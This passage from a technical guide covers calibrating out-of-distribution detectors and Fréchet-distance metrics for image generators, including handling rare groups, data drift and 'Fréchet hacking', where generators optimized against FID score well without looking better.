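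Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, propose a compromise that also uses positions on a normal curve, but adds the squares of those on the unusual side and nearly ignores the rest. With CIFAR-10, house numbers and other image collections, this did better than all three methods in the table and CSI, an earlier detector that combines 12 scores by a hand-made rule. All their scores came from one network, so the advantage may not carry over to scores from different encoders.

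Fisher's and Stouffer's methods assume that the scores are independent, which is unlikely for two scores of the same image. The evaluator can avoid this assumption by treating the combination as a new score. She uses one held-out set to convert each score to a p-value and another to compute a conformal p-value for the combined score. The false-alarm guarantee then holds however strongly the original scores are related.

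The same idea works for sets. ZID, introduced in *What FID Hides*, combines six measures of shift and spread, then calibrates the result with a permutation test. It detected the two-peaked set in all 20 repetitions. It can also show whether a set varies too little or too much, which a Fréchet distance can't.

### False alarms on valid rare groups

A detector with an overall false-alarm rate of 5% can have a much higher rate on a small group. If white tigers make up one in 1,000 ordinary images, flagging every one of them would add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate.

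Whitened CLIP's scores separate common from rare captions with an AUROC of 0.78. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5% of the common captions would flag about 29% of the rare ones. For MovMF-CLIP, with an AUROC of 0.58, the figure would be about 9%.

The evaluator should collect valid examples of each rare group that matters, keep them out of the reference set, and count how many she would flag. If she flags none of 60, the group's true flag rate is probably below 5%. If the rate is too high, she can add other examples of the group to the reference set and recalibrate, or calibrate the group separately. Separate calibration requires at least 19 held-out images from the group to reach a p-value of 0.05, and she must know which group each new image belongs to.

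### When ordinary inputs change

Ordinary inputs change over time as cameras, seasons and users change. One sign of this is a rise in the share of inputs with p-values below 0.05, although an increase in OOD inputs would cause the same rise.

Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, describe a check that needs less computation than a permutation test. They split the training data, some reference data and the new data into equal numbers of batches. They measure the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a new batch, and run a paired t-test on the differences between the two distances. When nothing has changed, both distances have the same bias, so it cancels on average. They tested MMD and two other distances, but not the Fréchet distance. For 5,000 data points they recommend roughly 50 to 70 batches, which leaves 100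 or fewer points in each, probably too few for a Fréchet distance on Inception embeddings.

If the evaluator knows what has changed, she may be able to correct for it. For example, if night photographs have become twice as common but are otherwise the same, she can give held-out night photographs more weight when she computes p-values, in proportion to the change in frequency. *Almost Controlled* (2026) proves that Benjamini–Hochberg doesn't always keep the FDR below its limit with these weighted p-values. A different procedure by Jin and Candès does keep it below the limit.

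Otherwise she needs new held-out images. She shouldn't use only the inputs that the detector recently accepted, because they exclude the highest-scoring 5% of ordinary images. A new 5% threshold set on them would flag almost 10% of ordinary images, and repeating the update would make the threshold even stricter. Instead, she can take a random sample of all recent inputs, both accepted and flagged, and remove the OOD ones by hand.

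### Optimizing against a score

Calibration also fails when someone has selected or optimized the inputs to get low rarity scores. Suppose a program generates five OOD images and keeps the one with the lowest score. If the detector catches 52% of such images and the five outcomes are independent, the kept image passes 96% of the time.

The score comes under much stronger optimization pressure when a generator is trained on it. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained generators directly to lower a Fréchet distance. They kept the computation manageable by maintaining running statistics for a large number of generated images but adjusting the generator only through the latest batch of about 1,000. One generator reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet, lower than the 1.68 for real validation images. Yet people can still tell generated images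 from real ones, and the generator with the lowest FID often didn't produce the best-looking images.

*Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) uses each image's effect on the FID as a reward in reinforcement learning, but leaves the generator unchanged.

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the resulting problem "Fréchet hacking". Adding a single pattern of visible noise to a generator's images improved its FID from 3.31 to 2.56. In another experiment, 25,000 further training steps improved the Inception-based distance by 29.4%, while the CLIP-based distance, which was not used in training, got 8.5% worse. *What FID Hides* optimized 512 images of pure noise to match the mean and covariance of real ones. These noise images reached an FID of 24.7, better than the 58.6 scored by 512 held-out real images.

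Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered the FID just by selecting among generated faces. They describe such changes as exploiting a "perceptual null space", because the score changes without a visible change in quality. A distance far below that of ordinary batches of the same size is therefore suspicious, as is one far above it, and the evaluator can calibrate a threshold at each end.

*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) reports that settings which make each image match its prompt better can raise the FID. A project that accepts only generators with a low FID may therefore reject the better ones.

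Measuring with other encoders helps, as the CLIP result shows. Yang and colleagues divide each encoder's distance by its distance for real validation images, then average the results over six encoders. Real images score 1 on this measure and their best generator scored 1.89, so its images were still clearly distinguishable from real ones. But a second score is no longer an independent check once people choose generators by it, so the evaluator should keep at least one encoder out of all training and tuning. Anyone deliberately evading a detector likewise looks for inputs that score well on it, and calibration on ordinary inputs offers no guarantee against them.

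She should also look at some of the inputs that pass. In the base-rate example, 48 of the 9,453 accepted inputs were OOD, or about one in 200, so a random sample of a few dozen would probably contain none.
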